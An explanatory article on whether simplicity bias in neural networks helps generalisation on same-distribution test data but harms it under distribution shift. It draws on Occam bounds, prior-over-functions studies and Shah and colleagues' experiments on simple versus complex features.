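# Does Simplicity Bias Help or Harm Generalisation? Same-Distribution Test Data versus Distribution Shift

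## What are simplicity bias, the iid setting and distribution shift?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to choose simpler functions or features among those that fit the training data. It is a form of inductive bias, which is any preference that determines how a learner generalises beyond its training examples. Every learner needs one because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples. This need is clear in neural networks, which are functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They can fit even randomly assigned labels, yet after ordinary training they usually predict well on new examples.

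Simplicity bias has been used to explain both why neural networks do well on test data from the training distribution and why they can fail when the distribution shifts. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) makes the first claim, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) continues the argument. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that a network can rely on the simplest predictive feature alone, and that this could explain why seemingly benign changes in the data reduce its accuracy so much. Both claims can be true of the same network because they concern different test data.

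### Distributions and features

In supervised learning, a program fits a function to examples, each of which pairs an input (say, a photograph) with a label (the animal in it). Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a probability distribution, which determines how often each kind of input appears and which labels go with it. The program learns from examples drawn from the training distribution, and its accuracy is then measured on examples drawn from the test distribution.

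In the iid (independent and identically distributed) setting, training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Accuracy on such test data is called in-distribution accuracy. Researchers estimate it by setting aside a random part of the data before training and testing the model on it afterwards. With 10,000 test images, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of at most about one percentage point.

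Distribution shift means that the test examples come from a different distribution than the training examples. Accuracy on those test examples is called out-of-distribution accuracy, and a high score on the set-aside data no longer guarantees that it will be high.

A feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the label. A core feature is one whose relation to the label holds in every distribution of interest, while a spurious feature predicts the label in training but not in all of those distributions. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two further properties of features. Predictivity is how accurately the feature alone predicts the label in the training distribution, and availability is how easily a given network extracts the feature from the input.

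### Background or shape: a worked example

Suppose half of a set of photographs show cows, mostly on grass, and half show camels, mostly on sand. A program could learn to classify them by the background, which matches the label in 95% of the training images. Or it could use the animal's shape, which gives the right answer for 93% of images in every distribution, because the animal is blurred or half hidden in the rest.

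The training images in which the background agrees with the label form the majority group, and the remaining 5% form the minority group. The background rule is right on every majority image and wrong on every minority image, so its accuracy on any test set is the share of images in which the background agrees with the label. The shape rule is 93% accurate whatever that share is.

| Background agrees with the label at test | Accuracy of the background rule | Accuracy of the shape rule |
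|---|---|---|
| 95% (iid setting) | 95% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 93% |

In the iid setting, the background rule classifies 20 more images per thousand correctly than the other rule. It loses this lead once agreement falls below 93%. At 50% agreement it does no better than chance, and at 10% it does far worse.

Using both features would not help in the iid setting. If their errors are independent, then among 10,000 training images there are 665 in which the background is right and the shape wrong, against 465 the other way round. The best possible rule therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, which is the same as using the background alone. A learner that learns this rule has done as well as it can on the training distribution, and testing it on held-out data from that distribution will not expose the problem with relying on the background.

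The arithmetic so far involves only predictivity. If the background is also the simpler of the two features, simplicity bias favours it too, and the learner could rely on it even if it were slightly less predictive than the other feature.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a real data set this way. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. They estimated the in-distribution accuracy of a standard image network, ResNet-50, by weighting each combination of bird and background as in training, and got 97.3%. On the worst combination, its accuracy was 60.0%. A rule that used only the background would have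 scored zero there, so the network must have used the bird too, but not enough.

A similar drop in accuracy appears with ordinary photographs, not just artificial images of pasted birds. The CounterAnimal data set, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes, sorts photographs of 45 kinds of animal into those with a usual background for the species and those with an unusual one, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, are much less accurate on the unusual set.

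### Ways in which test data depart from training data

The lower rows of the table are cases of correlation shift: a feature's relation to the label weakens, vanishes or reverses. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give it a formal definition. Write p for probabilities in training and q for those at test. Correlation shift comes from non-core features whose values z occur in both distributions but go with different labels, so that p(y | z) differs from q(y | z) for some label y. Its size, for a feature with separate values, is

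D = ½ Σ_z √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|.

For the cows and camels, this gives 0.45 when agreement falls to 50% and 0.85 when it falls to 10%, equal to the accuracy that the background rule loses. A common experimental example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where each colour is associated with one label in training and the other at test.

A much milder departure is a fresh test set gathered in nearly the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built such sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. They returned to the original image sources and followed the original labelling instructions, yet the models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. These falls were too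 large to be due to chance. Years of tuning to the old test sets could not explain them either, since the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, and later models lost less accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

Part of the drop in accuracy on the ImageNet replica comes from scoring, because many photographs show several things but the usual score accepts only one label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) rescored 315 networks. The drop was roughly 6 to 14 points with a single accepted label, 0 to 11 when any valid label counted, and 0 to 6 with a further multi-label score. For CIFAR-10, there is good evidence that the old and new images differ, since *AutoSciDACT* (2025) told the two sets apart with a statistical test. Such replications are therefore close to the iid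 setting but not strictly within it. Ye and colleagues also measured some correlation shift between ImageNet and its replica, so there is no sharp boundary between these replications and the cow-and-camel case.

Test inputs can also be of a kind that never occurs in training. Ye and colleagues call this diversity shift, where some feature values have zero probability in one of the two distributions. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with data from the function cos(X₁)·cos(X₂). The training set leaves out one connected region, about as wide as the function's waves, and the test points come from that region. The function is the same there as elsewhere and no correlation has broken, but the training examples don't determine its values in that region, so the learner's predictions there depend on its inductive bias.

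For programs that process sequences, the new inputs are often longer sequences or new combinations of familiar parts. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) defines length generalisation as success on sequences longer than those in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied new combinations by training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to apply chains of simple operations to strings of letters. A model might be trained on "sort, then shift each letter by one" and tested on "shift, then sort". The models scored 90 to 100% on new strings with familiar chains. On new chains, models trained only on final answers scored near zero when no test chain computed the same overall function as a training chain.

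### What counts as simple

Both claims about simplicity bias depend on the word "simplicity", which researchers use in several senses. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds "no consensus" on its definition. Five measures of simplicity recur in the evidence.

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by counting the linear pieces in a classifier's decision boundary, which is where its answer switches from one class to the other. A feature is simple if a boundary with few pieces is enough to reach the best accuracy that the feature allows. For examples on a line, one cut separates the classes if all the negatives lie left of zero and all the positives lie right of it, but four are needed if the classes alternate over five stretches of the line. Paren objects that the count is hard to obtain outside toy data.

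Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a function or a data set under a fixed code. The thousand-digit string 0101… has a short description ("repeat 01 five hundred times"), while a thousand coin tosses usually take about a thousand bits. No program can compute the shortest description in general, so researchers use the output of a compression algorithm such as Lempel-Ziv instead. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) sums two description lengths, the bits for the model and the bits for the labels once the model is known. In the cow-and-camel example, the labels of 1,000 training images take about 286 bits given the background rule and 366 given the shape rule, not counting the bits for the rules themselves.

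A third measure, sensitivity, measures how easily a small change to the input alters the output. For binary strings, *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses average sensitivity, which is the number of digits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings. A function that returns the first digit has sensitivity 1. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is even, has sensitivity n on strings of length n, because every flip changes the answer. The measure suits binary strings better than images or other continuous inputs, so *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) proposes perturbing all the inputs at once.

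Frequency is a related measure of simplicity. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves, and a simple one consists mostly of slow, low-frequency waves. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluate a network on a regular grid of inputs, split the result into waves, and average their frequencies, weighting each by the strength of its wave. A function with nine tenths of its weight on frequency 1 and one tenth on frequency 10 scores 1.9, compared with 5.5 if the weights are equal.

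Finally, some researchers define "simple" as whatever a network learns first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes the clearest case, a two-layer linear network. Under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, the network learns the components of its task one at a time, and it learns a component four times as strong in about a quarter of the time. Under spectral gradient descent, which adjusts the weights differently, it learns all of them at once, so the order depends on the training method as well as the task. The order also depends on predictivity, as *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a spurious label's measured availability rises with its correlation to the true label.

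These measures often agree. Teney and colleagues found frequency and compressibility closely correlated across networks with random weights, and Paren expects the same of most functions that nobody has built to make the measures disagree. Parity is an exception, because its rule fits in a line but its sensitivity is as high as possible. Hahn and Rofin show why transformers struggle to learn it even though they can represent it. Shah's alternating stretches are another exception, because they repeat and so are quick to describe, but they need many cuts.

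Measures of simplicity bias also disagree in large trained models. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, altered a CLIP model in steps meant to strengthen its simplicity bias. The model's sensitivity to low frequencies, relative to high ones, rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older sensitivity measure that ignores frequency barely moved from 0.31. A result about "simple" features found with one measure therefore needs separate evidence before it can be extended to another.

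## Why does preferring simple functions help when the distribution stays the same?

If a short rule fits thousands of independent examples, luck is a poor explanation for the fit. There are few short rules, so a learner that searches only among them has few chances of finding a bad one that happens to match the data. Learning theorists call the theorem behind this reasoning the Occam bound. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved an early version in *Occam's razor* (1987), showing that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the data is also an efficient learning algorithm.

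### The Occam bound

The bound requires a code, fixed before the learner sees any data, that gives every function a description in bits. Let ε be a function's error, the probability that it mislabels an example from the training distribution. The three-step proof follows Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* (1994).

1. A function with error ε labels one random example correctly with probability 1 − ε. It therefore fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
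2. At most 2^K functions have a description of K bits. The probability that any of them with an error above ε fits all m examples is therefore at most 2^K · e^(−εm).
3. Setting this probability equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every K-bit function that fits all m examples has an error of at most

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The learner need not choose K in advance. If no description is the beginning of another, 2^(−K) summed over all functions is at most 1. Each function can then be assigned δ · 2^(−K) of the permitted failure probability δ, so the bound holds for all description lengths at once.

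For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these limits:

| Description length K | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.7% |
| 1,000 bits | 7.0% |
| 5,000 bits | 34.7% |
| 10,000 bits | 69.3% |

About 10^30 functions have 100-bit descriptions. A function with an error of 1% fits all 10,000 examples with a probability of only about 2 × 10^(−44), so even among 10^30 such functions, there is almost no chance that any fits them all. At the other end of the table, 10,000 bits are enough to list the 10,000 yes-or-no labels. Such a list doesn't help predict the labels of new inputs, and the bound is accordingly worse than the 50% error of a coin toss.

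A function's description can get longer with more data and still give a useful bound, as long as its length grows more slowly than the number of examples.

A similar bound covers functions that make some mistakes in training. In the version used by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, the true error exceeds the training error by at most √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m). For 100 bits and 10,000 examples, the limit is 6 percentage points. They also apply the bound to picking the best of many models on one set of held-out data. Even with 100 million models and 20,000 held-out examples, the chosen model's error on new data will, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 points of its held-out error. This helps explain why years of tuning to the same test images did so little damage in the replications by Recht and colleagues.

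### Where the iid assumption enters

The first step of the proof uses both parts of the iid assumption. We can multiply the probabilities for single examples because the examples are independent. Because training and test examples come from the same distribution, the ε that determines whether a function survives training is also that function's error on test data. Kearns and Vazirani explicitly draw the examples from a fixed distribution and measure predictive power on that same distribution.

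After a distribution shift, a function has one error rate on the training distribution and another on the test distribution, and fitting the training examples is evidence only about the first. Suppose that, in the cow-and-camel example, the background agreed with the label in every training image. The background rule takes very few bits and would fit any number of training examples, because its error on that distribution would be zero, but it would fail on test images where the background and label disagree. The bound still holds, but only for error on the training distribution. More training examples would tighten it without making it apply to the test distribution.

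### Why the bound alone does not justify simplicity

The proof works by counting functions and doesn't use the fact that a short description is simple in any ordinary sense. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the guarantee comes entirely from the small number of candidates. He gets the same kind of guarantee from a small set of enormously long rules picked by an arbitrary formula.

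A simpler version of his example uses a list of 1,000 rules, each a million bits long, drawn at random before anyone looks at the data. If one of them fits all 10,000 examples, its error is at most (ln 1,000 + ln 20) / 10,000, or about 0.1%, which is a better guarantee than a 100-bit rule gets. But a random rule has only a 2^(−10,000) chance of matching 10,000 yes-or-no labels, so the list will almost certainly contain no rule that fits. Any code fixed in advance gives a valid bound, but the bound is useful only if the code happens to give a short description to a function that fits the data. A preference for simplicity therefore helps only when the target, the function that produces the labels, has a short description in the learner's code.

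Philosophers disagree about how much of Occam's advice still holds given this point. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, rejects the 1987 theorem as a reason to prefer simple hypotheses, and offers a similar theorem for algorithms that favour complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that these "Anti-Occam" algorithms leave out essential parts of the original definition and cannot be as efficient as Occam algorithms. Shalizi considers Herrmann's algorithms well defined, but says that they, like the original Occam algorithms, depend on how hypotheses are written down.

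Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a more limited justification based on the simplicity of a whole class of functions. He measures this by the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A learner restricted to a simpler class, where this number is smaller, has a better guarantee of getting close to the best function in that class. But the best function in a very simple class may be poor, so the learner has to use prior knowledge to decide how simple the class should be.

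### No free lunch, and the structure of real data

Without any such knowledge, preferring simple functions does not help on average, and neither does preferring complex ones. Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem states that, averaged over all possible ways of giving the inputs yes-or-no labels, every learner is right on exactly half of the inputs it has not seen. If a task has 128 possible inputs and the learner sees 64 of them with their labels, there are 2^64 ways to label the rest. For any unseen input, half of these give it a yes and half a no, so any prediction is right in half of the cases. A second version, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, states that for every learner there is a task on which it probably does badly although another learner would do perfectly.

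The usual answer is that real tasks are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. Almost all possible labellings are patternless, and the chance that a random string can be shortened by 100 bits is less than one in 10^29. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels have patterns by using trained networks to compress them. If a network assigns probability p to the correct label, encoding that label takes about log₂(1/p) bits, and describing the network takes additional bits. Even counting the network's description, they compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried to well below the length that random labels would need.

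They also tested whether the structure is specific to each field. They turned tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which makes no sense for such tables. The networks still predicted well, and an error bound based on their compressed size came close to their actual test error.

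This evidence is good for the kinds of data that researchers collect and publish, but it is empirical and does not refute the theorem. A preference for simplicity helps because the tasks people care about tend to have short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish the theorem from failures under distribution shift, since the theorem concerns which tasks a learner can solve.

### The code built into a network

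Writing down the weights of a neural network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, and with a description that long, the Occam bound is useless for 10,000 examples. But many different settings of the weights produce the same function, so the length of the list of weights greatly overstates the function's complexity.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis therefore look at the prior over functions, which is the probability P(f) that a network with random weights computes the function f. Under this prior, f can be encoded in log₂(1/P(f)) bits, and the Occam bound becomes (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m. The network needs few examples to learn a suitable function if random weights are likely to produce it.

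They measured the prior for a small network with seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. In ten billion random draws, a few functions came up repeatedly, and all the frequent ones had short descriptions by a Lempel-Ziv measure. If all functions were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), which puts the most common one at about 1%. Extended to all 2^128 functions, this formula gives probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude, although the samples covered only the top of that range.

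A result from algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest descriptions, led them to expect this pattern. For many simple maps from random inputs to outputs, an output of complexity K has probability at most 2^(−aK+b), where a and b are constants of the map. Any strong bias in such a map must therefore favour simple outputs, though the result does not prove that a given map is biased.

They then merged the ten classes of each image collection into two and calculated error bounds for networks trained on 10,000 images. The calculation used the combined prior probability of all functions that fit the training labels, and assumed that training picks each of these functions roughly in proportion to its prior probability. One of the three collections, Fashion-MNIST, contains small pictures of clothing.

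| Images | Convolutional network: error | Bound | Fully connected network: error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are much higher for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets, as are the real errors, and they also rose when Valle-Pérez and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random ones. But they are loose estimates of the error itself. The convolutional network's bounds imply that its prior encodes the 10,000 MNIST labels in roughly 2,000 bits but needs roughly 9,500 for CIFAR-10. The guarantee for CIFAR-10 is hardly better than guessing, yet the trained network gets 68% of the test images right, so something the bound doesn't capture must contribute.

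### What happens when the preference for simplicity is weaker

Another gap in this evidence was that nobody had been able to change a network's preference for simplicity very much, so some other property of networks might have explained the good results. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to change this preference, which they reported in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; final version published in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*).

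They kept the seven inputs but used ten-layer networks with the tanh activation function, which squashes each unit's output to between −1 and 1. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve and varied its width, the weight scale, from 1 to 8. At a scale of 1, the prior is close to that of the more common ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero. As the scale rises, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which similar inputs lead to unrelated outputs. In the limit of infinite depth and weight scale, all functions become equally likely, so the preference for simplicity disappears.

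A scale of 8 is still far from that limit, and the simplest functions remain about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Whether this preference is strong enough depends on how many complex functions there are. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so their total probability is about 2^K · P(f).

At a weight scale of 1, P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−K). This cancels the growth in the number of functions as K increases, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. A slightly weaker preference for simplicity only partly offsets that growth. If P(f) fell as 2^(−0.9K), for example, the functions of 100 bits would together be 256 times as likely as those of 20 bits. The preference is also too weak at a scale of 8, so a random network usually computes a complex function, even though each complex function is much less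 likely than a simple one.

To see how this affects learning, Mingard and colleagues chose target functions of varying complexity. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, so the training labels alone don't determine the answer on any test input.

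On simple targets, the networks with a weight scale of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a scale of 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training labels did no better than chance on any target. The networks with a scale of 1 typically found functions simpler than the target, while those with a scale of 8 typically found more complex ones.

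Mingard and colleagues also trained on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. The random learner did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, its error rose linearly with the limit, as the Occam bound does with K. The limit hardly affected the networks with a scale of 1, because they rarely found the more complex functions.

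The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, could still have been the source of the difference. To check this, they predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks would learn, without modelling the optimiser. They multiplied the total prior probability at each complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the survival probability from the Occam bound, using the lowest errors ε available at that complexity. The predictions matched the main features of the trained networks' results at both weight scales, for several targets and training set sizes. In this small system, at least, the prior and the data account for most of the results of training.

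The no-free-lunch theorem still applies, so better-than-chance results on simple targets require worse-than-chance results elsewhere. Half of all functions have close to the maximum complexity, and doing very slightly worse than chance on each of them is enough to offset the gains. But the network also does worse than chance on some functions that people would call simple. With five inputs and 16 training examples, Mingard and colleagues found that this happened with parity. The network also had difficulty with a function that only checks whether the last two digits are equal, which has a short Lempel-Ziv description but never appeared in 100 million random networks. Evidently, the functions that are simple for the network are not always the ones that are simple for the compression algorithm. With seven inputs and 100 training examples, the network learned both functions well.

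The experiment tests only the effect of weakening the preference for simplicity, because Mingard and colleagues could not strengthen it much. They also claim only to explain why networks with so many weights generalise at all. They treat the gains from careful tuning as a separate, second-order matter, and in the preprint they treat Shah and colleagues' objection the same way.

### Evidence from larger image data

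Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, again until they made no training errors. Test error rose with the weight scale and the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. On MNIST, they also estimated the complexity of the functions that untrained networks compute by counting how many images have a nearby point that gets a different label. Larger weight scales made complex functions much more common. When they randomised 25% or 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity lost much of their advantage.

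These results match the pattern in the seven-input system, but they are weaker evidence. The image networks are too large for Mingard and colleagues to calculate how well functions of each complexity can fit the data, so they could not repeat the prediction that tied the trained networks to the prior. The weight scale also sets where training starts, which could separately affect accuracy. The networks were plain, with layers of 200 units, trained on a small part of each collection, and far from the best available for images.

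## What did Shah and colleagues show?

The experiments so far tested networks on data from the training distribution, where a preference for simple functions helped. Shah and colleagues also wanted to explain what happens after a distribution shift. They found that the preference can be so extreme that a network uses only the simplest of several features, even when each one predicts the label perfectly.

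### The puzzle

Shah and colleagues started from a theory based on the margin, which is the distance from a classifier's decision boundary to the nearest training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step. If one straight boundary separates two classes, many others do too, and earlier theorists had proved that SGD leads linear networks, which have no non-linear units, to the one with the largest margin. A large margin helps explain good accuracy in the iid setting, because new examples that resemble the old ones will mostly fall on the correct side of the boundary.

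Margin theory accounts for the success of networks, but it also wrongly predicts that they should be robust. If every example lies far from the boundary, a small change to an input cannot alter the answer. Yet trained networks change their answers in response to adversarial perturbations, which are tiny input changes chosen for that purpose, and they lose accuracy under mild distribution shifts.

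The other explanation, that training favours simple functions, also had gaps. Shah and colleagues objected that its supporters left "simple" vague, which is a little unfair to Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who measured complexity by compression. Shah and colleagues also objected that earlier researchers who praised simplicity bias had used data in which every predictive feature was simple, so their networks had no complex features to neglect.

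### Data sets with features of known simplicity

To fill this gap, Shah and colleagues built data sets from two kinds of block. Each block is a single number that predicts the label perfectly. In a linear block, negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive ones between 0.1 and 1, so one cut separates them. In a k-slab block, the classes alternate over k separate intervals, so the boundary needs k − 1 linear pieces. By this count, a linear block is simpler than a 5-slab block, which is simpler than a 7-slab block.

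| Data set | Simplest feature | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | One linear block | 49 5-slab blocks |
| MS-(5,7) | One 5-slab block | 49 7-slab blocks |
| LSN | One linear coordinate | One 3-slab coordinate, plus random noise |
| MNIST-CIFAR | A handwritten digit | A photograph of a vehicle |

LMS-5 has 50,000 training examples. A random rotation mixes the 50 features, so a network cannot identify the linear feature from a single input number.

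By default, the gap between neighbouring slabs is 0.2, the same as the gap in the linear block, so the linear feature has no advantage in margin. In LMS-5, two examples of opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 in each of the 50 features, so they are at least 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41 apart. A boundary that used every feature could therefore stay at least 0.7 away from every example, while one that uses only the linear feature passes within about 0.1 of some examples. If training maximised the margin, it would find a boundary that uses every feature.

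MNIST-CIFAR is closer to real data. Each image stacks a digit from MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10, with zeros above cars in one class and ones above trucks in the other. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. As a reviewer of their draft pointed out, Shah and colleagues relied on intuition to claim that the digits are simpler than the photographs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give this intuition some support in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, where they note that zeros and ones are linearly separable.

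### Randomised accuracy

To find out which features a network uses, Shah and colleagues break the link between some of them and the label. Let S be a set of features. For each test example, they replace the values of S with values drawn at random from the whole data set, and leave the other features and the label alone. The new values are as common as before but carry no information about the label. The S-randomised accuracy of a classifier f is then

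P( f(x̄_S, x_rest) = y ),

where x̄_S stands for the redrawn values, x_rest for the untouched features and y for the label.

In the cow-and-camel example, this would mean giving every animal a background from a randomly chosen photograph. With equal numbers of cows and camels, the accuracy of a classifier that used only the background would drop to 50%, while the accuracy of one that used only the shape would not change.

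They also report AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the network's scores rank positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking gets 1.0, and a random one gets about 0.5 when the classes are balanced.

Neither number can rule out weak reliance on a feature. A network that gave the slabs a little weight might still rank every example correctly after randomisation, because the linear feature outweighed them. The team therefore compared the network's scores, called logits, before and after randomising a feature. An unchanged distribution of logits is much stronger evidence that the network does not use the feature.

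### What the theorem proves

Theorem 1 concerns LSN, a simplified data set with d coordinates:

- The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability.
- The linear coordinate x₁ equals y.
- The slab coordinate x₂ is 0 when y = −1, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability when y = 1.
- The remaining d − 2 coordinates are independent draws from a standard bell curve and carry no information about y.

The network has one layer of k hidden ReLU units:

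f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ).

The output weights vⱼ stay fixed at 1/√k or −1/√k, chosen at random, and training changes only the weights wᵢⱼ. The loss on an example is max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once the network classifies the example correctly with a margin y f(x) of at least 1.

The theorem makes four further assumptions, in which c is a constant:

- The initial weights are small random draws with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d).
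- The number of training examples lies between cd² and d^α/c for some α > 2.
- The dimension d is larger than a constant times √k log k.
- Each batch contains a fixed fraction of the data, and the step size η is at least of order 1/√(log d).

Under these conditions, after a bounded number of steps, the test error is at most one over a power of d. With a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, the weights of every hidden unit satisfy

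|w₁ⱼ| = (2/√k)(1 − c/√(log d)) + O(1/(√(dk) log d)),

|w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) log d)),

‖w₃ⱼ, …, w_dⱼ‖ = O(1/(√k log d)),

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". Ignoring logarithms, the weight on the linear coordinate is at least about √d times the weight on the slab, which stays close to its tiny initial value. The proof tracks the gradients, which push steadily on the linear weight but almost cancel out on the slab weight. The result holds even when the network has far more hidden units than it needs, up to nearly d² of them.

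The theorem applies only when the data has an enormous number of dimensions. Its proof requires d ≥ exp((8c′/η)²), where η is the step size and c′ is another constant. The published theorem includes this requirement only implicitly, in its condition on the step size. The area chair who handled Shah and colleagues' submission calculated that even with c′ = 10 and an unrealistically large step size of η = 1, the dimension would have to exceed e^6400, a number with 2,780 digits. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to the 50-dimensional data in the experiments.

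In the LSN setting of the theorem, the network also loses little margin by relying on the linear coordinate alone. The classes are 2 apart on the linear coordinate and 1 apart on the slab coordinate, so using both would increase the distance between the nearest opposite examples only from 2 to √5, or about 2.24. Shah and colleagues write that their claim holds even when the linear gap is much smaller than the slab gap, but the theorem as stated does not cover that case.

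A later theoretical paper, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), reaches a similar conclusion for other data. It argues that if simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, the network "forgets" all the others.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments show a much stronger effect than the theorem does, and they show it in networks of ordinary size. The table's rows for synthetic data come from fully connected networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units.

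| Data set | Network or number of complex features | AUC, simplest feature randomised | AUC, all other features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | 49 complex features | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| LMS-5 | 249 complex features | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 49 complex features | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 249 complex features | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | DenseNet-121 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

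In the second row, 249 features still predict the label perfectly after the linear one is randomised, yet the network does no better than chance. Randomising all 249 instead does not reduce its accuracy. In the networks whose logits Shah and colleagues plotted, randomising every complex feature left the distribution of the logits essentially the same. The effect does not depend on a straight boundary, since it also occurs on MS-(5,7), where even the simplest feature needs a boundary with four pieces. Convolutional networks and GRUs, a type of network for sequences, gave the same results on both data sets.

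When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image networks reached essentially 100% accuracy using only the digits. A GoogLeNet trained only on the photographs reached 95.4%. The digits were slightly more predictive as well as simpler, so this comparison isolates the effect of simplicity less well than the synthetic ones. The pattern was the same when the team replaced the digits with ones and fours, or the vehicles with aeroplanes and ships.

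Changing the training method made little difference. On LMS-7, which has 7-slabs in place of 5-slabs, Shah and colleagues tried every combination of three optimisers and four activation functions, and the AUC with the linear feature randomised stayed between 0.495 and 0.502. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had no effect. Neither did penalising large weights or multiplying the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simplicity by increasing the weight scale, but they used ten-layer tanh networks, whereas Shah and colleagues' networks had one hidden layer in these tests.

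The area chair had asked whether the effect requires many complex features alongside a single simple one. It does not, since it also appeared with only two features, one linear and one 7-slab, where the AUCs were 0.51 and 1.00.

The starting weights did matter in one experiment. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then mixed its weights with random ones and continued training on data that included a linear feature. When the slab-trained weights made up half of the mixture or less, the final network used only the linear feature. With a larger share, it still relied somewhat on the slabs, though much less than before. Even a network that started entirely from the slab-trained weights learned to use the linear feature too.

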